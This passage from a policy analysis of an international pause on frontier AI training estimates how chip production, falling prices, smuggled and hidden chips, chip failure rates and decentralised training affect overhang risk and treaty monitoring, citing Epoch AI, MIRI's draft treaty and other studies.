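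Falling chip prices make evasion cheaper. The sixteen H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025. The same capacity would cost $68,000 after five years and about $9,000 after ten on the recent trend, or $125,000 and $31,000 on the slower one. After ten years, the capacity of a single H100 would cost between $600 and $2,000, about the price of a laptop. If consumer hardware improved at the same rate, an office with twenty new computers could break the rule by accident.

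Leading chips also do about 40% more computation per watt each year, which doubles their efficiency about every two years. This makes hidden data centres harder to detect, because unusual power consumption is one of the main ways to spot them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, the same as 250,000 households. At that ratio, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would draw as much power as 12,500 households. After five years of efficiency gains, a cluster with the same computing power would draw the power of about 2,300 households, and after ten years, about 430.

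A violator might prefer to use more efficient chips to gain computing power rather than to reduce power draw. Computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so each dollar spent on chips still adds about the same power draw. A secret programme with a fixed budget would therefore get more computing power but be as easy to detect as before. A programme would become easier to hide only if it needed no more computing power than before.

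| Trend | Growth per year | Six months | Five years | Ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | 1.6 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | 1.2 | 7.3 | 54 |
| Performance per watt | 1.4-fold | 1.2 | 5.4 | 29 |

### Why the ten-year figure is unreliable

The first row of the table assumes that output doubles every nine months throughout the pause. That is a safe assumption for a six-month pause, but such growth is doubtful over five years and close to impossible over ten.

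Electricity is one limit. If computing power grows 10,000-fold and efficiency 29-fold, AI will need about 350 times as much power. AI data centres had a capacity of tens of gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Even from only 20 gigawatts, a 350-fold increase would reach 7,000 gigawatts, about twice the current average output of all the world's power stations. The five-year figure already implies several hundred gigawatts.

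Money is another constraint. With performance per dollar up 54-fold, a 10,000-fold rise in computing power would require nearly 200 times as much spending. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so that increase would take more than a third of the world's present economic output. Spending is already straining the largest buyers. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year.

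Chip factories may limit growth sooner than either. A single company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory inside them, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest features. All of them have to expand together, because the slowest to expand limits total output. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* adds that AI companies could once rent the chips they needed, but further growth depends on building new data centres and more chip factories, which takes much longer.

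Data on individual supercomputers support the same conclusion. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. The hardware for Colossus, one of these supercomputers, cost $7 billion. After ten more doublings in cost and power, a leading machine would cost $7 trillion and draw 300 gigawatts.

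Assuming that one of the limits takes effect gives a more useful range for a decade. If spending on chips stopped growing, the computing power sold each year would rise only as fast as performance per dollar, or 16-fold to 54-fold over ten years. If the electricity available to AI grew twentyfold and chips' energy efficiency kept improving at 40% a year, total computing capacity would rise about 580-fold. Plans for a ten-year pause should cover growth to anywhere from a few dozen to several hundred times today's stock of computing power.

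### What a training ban does to demand

These figures also assume that demand for chips would be as high during a pause as before. AI is one of the major markets for graphics processors and the only market for Google's TPU chips, as AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) points out. A ban on the most ambitious uses of AI should therefore slow investment in both kinds of chip.

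Most chips are not training leading models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage soon, particularly for the long tasks that AI agents perform. A company that could no longer train models could run existing ones on the same chips and keep ordering more for as long as customers paid. But the part of demand that a ban would reduce is growing. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

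The length of the pause would affect how chip buyers and investors react. Chips due for delivery within six months are mostly under contract, and buyers would have little reason to cancel them if they expected to resume training after a six-month pause. In a ten-year pause, companies would have to pay for new chips from what existing models earn, without the prospect of better models. Lenders might withdraw quickly, particularly from companies that spend more than they take in. Orders would then probably fall a long way, but nobody has estimated how far, and it would be rash to plan a long pause on the assumption that demand will collapse by itself.

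### How an overhang builds up

*Cruxes for overhang* (Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Impacts, 2023) defines an overhang as existing to the extent that leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they were allowed to. For an overhang to exist, the restriction has to end suddenly or someone has to evade it, and developers have to be able to catch up with where they would have been without it.

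Suppose that a five-year pause holds the largest training runs at their old size while everything else continues. The world's stock of chips grows a hundredfold. Researchers keep finding better methods at, say, half the usual rate, which cuts the compute needed for a given capability 16-fold. When the pause ends, a company that has kept its share of the world's chips can train with a hundred times as much compute as before. Combined with the better methods, this is equivalent to a 1,600-fold increase in compute with the old methods.

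Before the pause, training compute for leading language models grew about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and methods improved about threefold, for a combined rate of 15-fold a year. At that pace, a 1,600-fold increase is a little under three years of progress. A five-year pause therefore stores up less progress than it prevents, because chip production was growing more slowly than the largest training runs. But if developers used that stored progress in two six-month steps, they would fit nearly three years of development into one year.

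It is uncertain whether developers could move that fast. Stein-Perlman describes two extreme models. In one, capability follows an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as they are free to. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate from the point where it stopped. The actual outcome would fall somewhere between the two. A training run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP goes better if the same team did one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier, and a pause removes that practice. It also removes some of the revenue, new staff and AI research tools that new models would have brought.

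The size of the jump depends on how long the pause lasted, how many chips factories made during it, how much research continued, how suddenly the limit ends, and how much experience developers need at each scale. In principle, governments control most of these factors.

Chips also matter after training. A reader of Stein-Perlman's essay estimated that GPT-4 took about 10,000 processors to train but only about eight to run. A company with a hundred times its old stock of chips could run a huge number of copies of a new system as soon as it was ready, and set many of them to work on AI research. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) extends this point into a criticism of the AI Futures Project's plan, under which more and more companies and countries would hold enough chips and algorithms during the 2030s for AI to improve itself dangerously fast. The plan would also make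 companies publish any new algorithms, and a consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A defector could start using all the banned techniques almost at once. Forethought thinks one such project might reach superintelligence within a week.

The one-week estimate is speculative, but the problem does not depend on it. Chips and methods that accumulate during a pause make a breach more rewarding and shorten the warning time, so a large overhang threatens the pause long before it officially ends.

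### The case against a six-month pause, and the replies

Critics used the overhang argument against the open letter of March 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate held later that year, reports that the organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause. Companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Hardware would keep improving during the pause, and every company would rush to use the accumulated gains when it ended. Six months of gradual progress, which lets developers find and fix faults in weaker systems, would become one jump.

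The mechanism is plausible, but its effect over six months is small. The stock of chips grows 1.6-fold, and methods, advancing at half the usual rate, improve by a factor of about 1.3. Together these gains add up to about three months of ordinary progress, available when the pause ends. This is at most a weak reason to reject a short pause. A stronger objection is that a pause that fits within the companies' normal preparation time changes almost nothing.

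The argument is stronger against long pauses. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, assumes that performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which would make systems at least 16 times faster after a decade and 256 times faster after two. Most pause proposals would not restrict hardware research, partly because many other industries use the same chips. Belrose argues that lifting the limit gradually would only partly help, because the hardware that developers may legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose also doubts that real governments would manage a careful phase-out.

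*Against argument from overhang risk*, written in August 2023, replies that a pause would reduce demand for almost everything that drives AI progress. Companies would invest less in chip design and factories, and fewer people would enter the field. Many of the steps in AI development have to happen in sequence, so a developer could not make up all the missed ones at once. The essay adds that an overhang leaves safety researchers with less time only if developers use it up faster than they would have passed through the same stages without a pause.

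In reply, one commenter estimated that a three-year pause would multiply the computing power a dollar buys by 64, and the effective size of a training run by 32,000 after including better algorithms and bigger budgets. The hardware estimate is far too high. At the rate Epoch AI has measured since, computing power per dollar grows 3.3-fold in three years. Other commenters made more persuasive points about demand, noting that chips have many other buyers, that cuts in hardware research would take a few years to begin, and that people would avoid the field only if they expected the pause to last more than about five years.

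The historical evidence is thin but favours the sceptics. AI Impacts searched several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example of an externally imposed pause followed by catch-up growth. The closest was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, but engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 someone put a jet engine in a record-breaking car, and speeds rose very quickly for two years without quite reaching the old trend. Fast cars are a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so engine development did not depend on them. AI is a large part of the market for the chips it uses, so the same pattern is less likely.

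AI Impacts also argues that governments rarely lift a temporary ban completely and tend to extend it or replace it with permanent rules, as happened with recombinant DNA. This lowers the risk of a sudden restart, but none of the earlier cases involved both an input that doubled every nine months and a group of very rich companies waiting to use it. AI Impacts still considers an overhang possible, but not the most likely result of a pause.

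### Slowing down without stopping

Some people prefer a slowdown to a pause for this reason. A pause has to end at a moment someone chooses, while a slowdown can continue until developers reach whatever level of AI they are aiming for. There is then no day when the limit disappears and companies rush to use everything they have saved. Stein-Perlman similarly recommends that a limit on training compute should rise gradually instead of expiring.

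A slowdown still builds up an overhang if the permitted growth in training runs is slower than the growth in chip capacity. Suppose the rules let training runs grow 1.5-fold a year while capacity grows 2.5-fold. After five years, the ratio of capacity to permitted training size is about 13 times what it was at the start, compared with about 100 times under a full pause. If the agreement collapses then, developers can use all the spare capacity at once. A slowdown therefore avoids the need for a planned restart, but an unplanned one is still possible. It is also harder to run than a full pause, since governments have to agree on a growth rate and keep adjusting it.

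An unplanned restart can also undo a pause. In a note that Astral Codex Ten published with its summary, Stein-Perlman warns that the United States might end a pause early because it saw China catching up. This would be especially harmful if the pause was meant to last until developers had made slow, permitted progress through the dangerous stages, because they would then use the whole overhang while the plan still depended on leaving it unused.

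### What an announced end date rewards

Suppose governments announce that a pause will end in exactly five years. A company that wants to train the first large model afterwards needs a working data centre on the day the pause ends. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so construction has to start by the end of the third year.

The company has good reason not to buy its chips much earlier. If it waits a year, each dollar buys 49% more performance. Chips also go out of date. Epoch AI found that, for leading designs, a median of 3.9 years passed between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. In the early years, it makes more sense to collect things that keep their value, such as land, grid connections, contracts for factory output, training data and ideas for new algorithms.

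A company that wants more chips for the end of a pause can't wait until the last month to buy them, because its rivals want the same chips and neither TSMC nor the memory makers can suddenly multiply their output. Each company gains by ordering a little before the others, so orders move forward and the factories expand to meet them. Stockpiling costs little because the chips can earn money running existing models until the pause ends. From outside, such a stockpile looks just like an ordinary cloud business.

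A six-month pause would end long before a data centre begun on its first day was ready, so companies would mostly prepare the training runs they had already planned and start them the day after the pause ended.

If production grows 2.5-fold a year, 84% of the chips in existence at the end of a five-year pause will have been made in its last two years. Halting deliveries in those two years would leave the stock at 16 times its original size instead of 100 times. But governments would have to impose their strictest rule when companies were most impatient for the pause to end.

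If the pause ends on a condition instead of a date, companies don't know when to have new capacity ready, although they will start building once they see that the condition is nearly met. A limit on training runs that rises gradually after the pause discourages building more strongly, because it removes most of the reward for having extra capacity at the restart. If the limit starts at its old level and rises fivefold a year, a company with a hundred times its old capacity has to wait almost three years before it can use all of it in one run, so buying that much in advance would be a bad investment. This works only if companies believe the limit will hold, and Belrose's doubt about careful phase-outs applies here as well.

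### Four production policies

Governments can let factories produce freely, allow deliveries only to monitored sites, cap output or halt AI chip production altogether. The table gives the world's stock of AI computing power as a multiple of the stock when the pause begins. The cap holds the computing power sold each quarter at its level on the first day of the pause, and the figures don't account for chips wearing out.

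| Policy | Six months | Five years | Ten years | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free production | 1.6 | 100 | 10,000 on trend, more likely hundreds | Overhang and escaped chips both grow |
| Monitored sites only | 1.6 | 100 | The same | Overhang remains |
| Cap at present output | 1.5 | 5.6 | 10 | Scarcity, and rewards for smuggling |
| Production halt | 1 | 1 | 1 | Cost to everyone who uses AI |

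In a six-month pause, halting chip production instead of letting it continue would make little difference to the stock of chips. A halt would keep the stock from growing 1.6-fold, but it would idle an industry with quarterly sales of about $60 billion. Unrestricted production is good enough, though it would be worth recording from the first day where new chips go, because chips are much harder to trace once they have been sold.

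Unrestricted chip production is hard to defend in a five-year pause. Sending chips only to monitored sites costs little and deals with the most urgent problem, which is chips escaping oversight. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project would have the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips and locate all existing ones. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare, and that monitoring equipment might add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of a new data centre.

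Small gaps in monitoring become a problem as the stock of chips grows. If inspectors can account for 99% of the chips and the stock grows a hundredfold, the chips they miss equal the whole original stock. To rule out a secret programme of a given size, the share they miss would have to shrink as fast as the stock grows. Monitoring also does nothing about the overhang, because a government that leaves the agreement keeps its monitored chips. Plan A relies on the agreed destruction of data centres to deal with that danger.

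A cap on annual output greatly reduces both problems, because the stock then grows by a fixed amount each year instead of exponentially. The present stock equals only about thirteen months of present output, so even a cap imposed on the first day of a five-year pause leaves the stock at 5.6 times its original size. Delay makes the final stock much larger. If governments wait one year and then cap output at its level at the time, the stock ends at about 12 times its original size. It ends at about 24 times if they wait two years and about 44 times if they wait three.

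The cap has to apply to computing power, not the number of chips. The performance of each chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. At that rate, factories held to a fixed number of chips would sell ten times as much computing power by the end of the fifth year as at the start. Computing power can grow much faster than the number of chips even within a few months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65%, while their total computing power doubled.

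Governments could enforce a cap by refusing to allow new chip factories and new chip-printing machines, which are few, large and slow to replace. One commenter on *Against argument from overhang risk* recommends pausing chip factories instead of training runs, because an industry that opens a large factory five years late can't make up the time as software developers can. China would have to join, because a cap on TSMC alone would give it a strong reason to expand production at Huawei, whose chips come from a separate manufacturing chain and made up about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

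For a five-year pause, monitoring chip deliveries from the start and capping production early would achieve most of what a halt in production could. But the cap would raise prices for hospitals and schools as well as laboratories, because demand for running AI models is already close to outgrowing supply. It would also make smuggled chips more valuable.

A ten-year pause needs the cap on chip production from the first day, and even that may not be enough. Designers could still improve performance per dollar and per watt, so after ten years a small number of new chips could replace a large old cluster. Preventing this would also mean restricting better chip designs, including those for ordinary computers. *Pause For Thought* argues that governments would eventually have to restrict computing ever more severely or accept that someone will train advanced AI. It reports that even drastic limits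 on compute in a forecasting tool delayed the arrival of transformative AI from 2040 to 2070 at most.

A production halt is the only one of the four policies that would shrink the stock of AI chips, because the chips generally last several years and those that failed would not be replaced. It would also slow the restart, because factories would have to rebuild production lines and find staff again. But TSMC also makes smartphone chips, so inspectors would have to tell forbidden chips from permitted ones inside working factories for years. As the remaining chips failed, people would gradually lose the AI systems they already had, and each government would be tempted to keep a production line running in secret. A halt makes most sense as a reserve measure in a long pause, for use if a cap fails or algorithms improve much faster than expected.

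## Chips outside monitoring

Controls on factories and deliveries cover only the chips made after a pause begins. By the end of 2025, the world had AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 20 million H100s. Governments do not know where all of these chips are, and a secret programme could start using the untracked ones on the first day of a pause.

### Why the number matters more than the share

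Suppose a pause begins with 25 million H100-equivalents in the world, of which 500,000, or 2%, are missing. If factories keep producing chips, inspectors track every new one, and the stock grows a hundredfold in five years, the missing share falls to 0.02%. But the missing chips still do as many operations per second as at the start, and with better algorithms each operation achieves more.

Scher and colleagues use this reasoning against plans to monitor only new chips on the assumption that they will far outnumber the old ones. They argue that the danger comes from "the absolute number of unmonitored chips".

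A hidden project's share of the world's chips matters if legal development continues. In the first half of Plan A's decade, monitored companies keep building stronger systems with more chips, so a hidden project with a fixed stock falls further behind them. In a full pause, legal developers stop advancing, and the hidden project only has to perform enough FLOP to train a forbidden system. Its share of the world's chips doesn't affect how long that takes.

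### Chips smuggled to China

The best-studied unmonitored chips are those that reached China in violation of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's, and about as much as xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the time.

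Epoch AI's researchers estimated this quantity in two ways. On the export side, they listed the alleged cases of diverted or missing chips in indictments and news investigations, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. The researchers then adjusted it down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undiscovered cases. They assumed that about a quarter of the diverted chips had been discovered, with a range from 10% to 80%. No one has measured this detection rate, and the researchers based it partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Their median estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

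The estimate from the Chinese side multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles, then added an allowance for chips that never pass through a seller. There may have been between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, and a typical one may have handled anywhere from a few hundred to 12,000 chips a year. The result was a median of about 700,000 chips and an upper limit of 2.3 million.

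Averaging the two estimates narrowed the range a little too much. Averaging reduces error only if the estimates are wrong for different reasons, and Epoch AI acknowledges that some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

An earlier report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), gives a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10% of the training compute that China acquired that year. The researchers extrapolated from known cases using a probabilistic model. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though they call this data patchy and probably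 unreliable.

Epoch AI puts the 2024 figure at 169,000 chips, close to the CNAS median. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI's model of the Chinese market follows the CNAS method. A mistake about how many chips a typical seller handles would therefore affect all three estimates.

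If China joined a pause in good faith, its officials could probably find most of these chips, because selling them is legal inside China and many presumably run in ordinary data centres. American inspectors would find it harder to check, because the manufacturers' sales records place the chips in other countries. The smuggling estimate is therefore best read as the number of chips in China that foreign inspectors could not trace through sales records. Legal imports are much easier to trace. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts them at a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents and describes this as its most reliable category, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales.

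The estimates leave out chips that went missing in other countries and all of 2026. By Epoch AI's figures, three times as much computing power was smuggled in 2025 as in 2024. No one knows whether the growth has continued. On paper, the United States has since loosened its controls, and the disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow.

### From chips to training time

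The training times given earlier use MIRI's rate for an H100, which assumes 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues call this rate realistic but optimistic. A more cautious estimate assumes 16-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second. It also assumes 40% utilisation, meaning that the chip does useful work at 40% of that maximum rate. Each chip then performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP a second, and every run takes two and a half times as long.

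| H100-equivalents | FLOP in a year | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> | Time to 10<sup>26</sup> | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 29 days | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 3 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 7 hours | 29 days | 10 months |
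| 500,000 | 6.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 2 months |

The times to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP are the times to reach MIRI's ceiling. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is about as large as the largest runs at the start of 2025. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a range of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for those runs. The last column is for the 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in the earlier illustration.

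A stock of 500,000 chips, well inside Epoch AI's range, could perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about six days. A hidden stock of that size is a threat from the first day of any pause, including a six-month one, even if algorithms don't improve.

Six days is a minimum, because it assumes that all 500,000 chips sit in one well-connected data centre. Smuggled chips have mostly arrived in much smaller lots. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and the largest single orders that CNAS describes involved a few thousand. If the chips were split into 500 separate clusters of 1,000, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take eight years, because it could use only one cluster. A programme also needs compute for experiments and failed attempts. Still, a single cluster of 10,000 chips, 2% of the total, would finish the run in ten months.

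Small clusters matter more the longer a pause lasts, because better algorithms let them train more capable systems. Sixteen H100s perform about 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a year, a five-hundredth of 10<sup>26</sup>, so algorithms would have to improve 500-fold before a cluster of that size could train a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP system within a year. That takes almost six years at threefold annual progress, 11 years at half that rate and 23 at a quarter of it. A cluster of 1,000 chips needs only an eightfold improvement, which takes two, four or eight years at the same rates. A six-month pause therefore doesn't need measures for either size. A five-year pause probably needs them for clusters of 1,000 chips, and one that lasts well over a decade may also need them for clusters of sixteen.

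### How long hidden chips keep working

If inspectors track all new production, a secret programme cannot replace the chips that break, and its stock shrinks over time. Nobody has good data on how quickly chips fail, because large AI data centres are only a few years old.

The longest public record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 graphics processors (GPUs). *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov et al., 2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation and found that reliability depended on how well the machine removed heat. Cold air entered each cabinet from below, so the bottom section was cooled best. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* reads the study's survival curves for that section as showing that more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years. After six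 years, survival was above 90% in the lowest positions but a little over 60% in the highest. *SSH-Net* (2026), a new analysis of the same data, confirms that GPUs at the top of the cabinets fared worse.

GPUs failed much faster across Titan as a whole than in its coolest part. *GATE* gives an average of 2.8 years before a GPU failed and converts this to a loss of about 30% of GPUs a year. That rate is too pessimistic for most other machines, because Titan's GPUs went through three rounds of repair for mechanical and circuit-board faults. The replacements fitted in 2017 lasted significantly longer than the originals.

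Titan is also a real example of chips ageing without enough spares. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that Oak Ridge's staff had replaced roughly 8,500 GPUs by early 2017. The staff could not replace the rest because Nvidia no longer made the part, so they used their spares to replace the GPUs that looked most likely to fail. Titan ran for another two years.

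For newer chips, SpaceDaily reported in December 2025 that a Meta study found an annual failure rate of 9% while training its Llama model. The rate is based on interruptions during a 54-day training run, and an interruption does not always mean a dead chip. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, followed 1,168 recent Nvidia GPUs at the University of Illinois for two and a half years. Staff could clear many of the serious errors by resetting the GPU or restarting its computer, and the machines were available 99.5% of the time. The researchers estimate that large systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to work around failures. A secret programme would have to keep a similar share of its working chips as spares.

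Newer chips may also be more fragile. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that H100s go less than a third as long between memory errors as A100s, the previous generation. Survival figures from a machine built in 2012 could therefore overestimate how long newer chips last.

Some writers give much shorter lifespans. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* estimates a useful life of one to three years, based partly on a claim by an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traces that claim to what looks like a paid interview, whose anonymous source had an incentive to sound certain. Google, however, says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full load, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Company statements deserve some suspicion too, but these are consistent with the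 lifespan of supercomputers, which typically serve for five to seven years according to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025).

Many estimates of a short chip life measure how long a chip is worth keeping when better ones are on sale, rather than how long it works. One example is the figure of about four years in frontier training, which IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* also gives. A company retires old chips because new ones do more work with the same electricity. A secret programme that can't buy new ones would keep the old ones until they broke.

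The table applies three constant failure rates to a hidden stock of 500,000 chips with no spare parts.

| Failures per year | Basis | Working after five years | Working after ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Coolest part of Titan | 450,000 (90%) | 410,000 (82%) |
| 9% | Meta's Llama training | 310,000 (62%) | 195,000 (39%) |
| 30% | Titan as a whole | 84,000 (17%) | 14,000 (3%) |

The middle row is the best single guess, so about three-fifths of a hidden stock would still work after five years and two-fifths after ten. The ten-year figures go beyond any observations. Failures usually become more common as equipment ages, which would make these figures too high. But the failure rates come from machines in heavy use, and chips that a programme used less would probably last longer.

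Hidden chips would have to fail very quickly for the stock to become less dangerous over time. Even if algorithms improved at only a quarter of their historical rate of threefold a year, the compute needed for a given system would fall by 24% a year, so the stock would have to lose 24% of its chips a year to cancel this out. If it lost 9% a year, the chips left after ten years could do about six times as much towards a forbidden system as the full stock could at the start. In the worst row of the table, the remaining 14,000 chips could still perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about seven months, even without better algorithms.

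Ageing limits the problem, because a hidden stock of chips loses raw computing power over time if nobody can add to it, and governments can plan for that decline. This depends on keeping new chips and spare parts away from the stock. MIRI's draft therefore treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and it bans the resale of their components. Governments might also buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them.

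### Scattered chips and consumer devices

Decentralised training means training one model on chips in several places that exchange results over a network. It matters for a pause because it could let many small clusters act as a large one. So far, such runs have stayed small because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful run as of July 2026 had reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used proper AI chips, not home computers.

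Even so small a fraction matters, because MIRI's ceiling is far below the frontier. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from *GATE*'s central figure of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the start of 2025, they had reached about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> by mid-2026. A thousandth of that is 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is half the draft's ceiling and well above its threshold for monitoring. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that scattered clusters could soon violate the terms of such a treaty, years before they could train anything close to the frontier.

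The rules therefore cannot treat each building separately. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they work together over a network, wherever they are. They also limit a cluster's total memory to that of sixteen H100s, which makes distributed training harder. It is unclear how well inspectors could enforce this against very small clusters.

Phones and home computers are a much more distant concern. Each device contributes very little, since it has much less memory than an AI chip and a slow connection to other devices. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, linked together. Astral Codex Ten, which reports the estimate, argues that the Chinese government might just manage to enlist that many devices but could not do it secretly.

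The estimate applies to current devices and current methods, and both will change. The AI Futures Project worries about growth in the number of devices. If production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level, the group would tax or cap it, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they could not train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

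Better algorithms could weaken this safeguard sooner. If the compute needed for a present-day frontier model fell 16-fold in five years, as half the historical rate implies, the required share of devices would drop to between 0.3% and 0.6%. After ten years at that rate, it would be a few devices in every ten thousand. These shares are probably too low, because no one has shown that so many weak devices can work together efficiently. They still imply that a five-year pause can leave phones and laptops unmonitored, while a pause of much more than ten years might require monitoring them. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

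### Finding the existing chips at the start

Large hidden stocks of chips are dangerous as soon as a pause begins, so waiting for them to wear out does not help. A pause of any length therefore needs to begin with a search for existing chips, starting with the largest clusters.

Asking owners to report their chips would not be enough. As Scher and colleagues point out, some would refuse, and China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Inspectors also can't verify how anyone uses a chip unless they know where it is.

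Governments could find only a small share of AI chips from public information. Epoch AI estimates that its database of GPU clusters covered 10% to 20% of the world's total by computing power in early 2025. It included less than 4% of Google's own AI chips and about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. To find the rest, governments would need inspections and the past few years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. Those records are most useful at the start of a pause, before more chips change hands.

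In an appendix to the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues set out a timetable for the search. Governments would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The remaining clusters, down to 16, would take up to two years. These deadlines closely track the time each size of cluster needs to reach the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For example, a cluster of 100 chips needs 117 days at MIRI's faster rate. The treaty text is stricter and gives countries 120 days for all clusters above 16. That looks too ambitious, because the group expects clusters below 100 to be difficult to find.

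The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips, Astral Codex Ten reports. Investigators would use customer records to trace chips outside large data centres. Reaching 98.5% in China would be difficult. If smuggled chips make up a third of the country's compute, inspectors would have to find at least about 95% of them, even if they found every other chip.

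The computing power of the missing 1.5% depends on the size of the total stock. By Epoch AI's figures, China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. 1.5% of that would be 30,000, enough to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about three months. The rest of the world had about 20 million, so 1.5% would be 300,000, which could perform the same computation in ten days if one programme controlled them all.

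The AI Futures Project calculates that a government using the 1.5% of chips it had hidden would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. Those chips could repeat a training run the size of the largest in early 2025 within days or months, but going far beyond that would take years of experiments on the same limited stock. The government would get there sooner if it obtained other developers' improved algorithms.

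Each year of delay also makes an adequate search harder. If the world's stock kept growing at its recent rate and governments began two years later, they would miss nearly seven times as much compute even if they still found 98.5% of the chips.

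## The time available to answer a secret programme

Inspectors can find a secret programme too late to do anything about it. The deadline for acting depends on catch-up time, the number of months the programme needs to draw level with the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models catch-up time and asks how long two rival governments would keep choosing to pause as it shrinks.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop when the leader develops AI that can automate software engineering, and one of them may later resume in secret. Gan presents the numbers as part of a scenario rather than as estimates.

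### Why catching up takes longer than the lead suggests

The follower makes progress in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month. It also learns from the leader by using the leader's methods, training on the outputs of its models or stealing its secrets. Gan calls this diffusion and assumes that it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. When the leader stops, diffusion slows down as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. The time to close the whole gap is

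*T*\* = ln(1 + *u*)/δ, where *u* = δ*G*<sub>0</sub>/*a*

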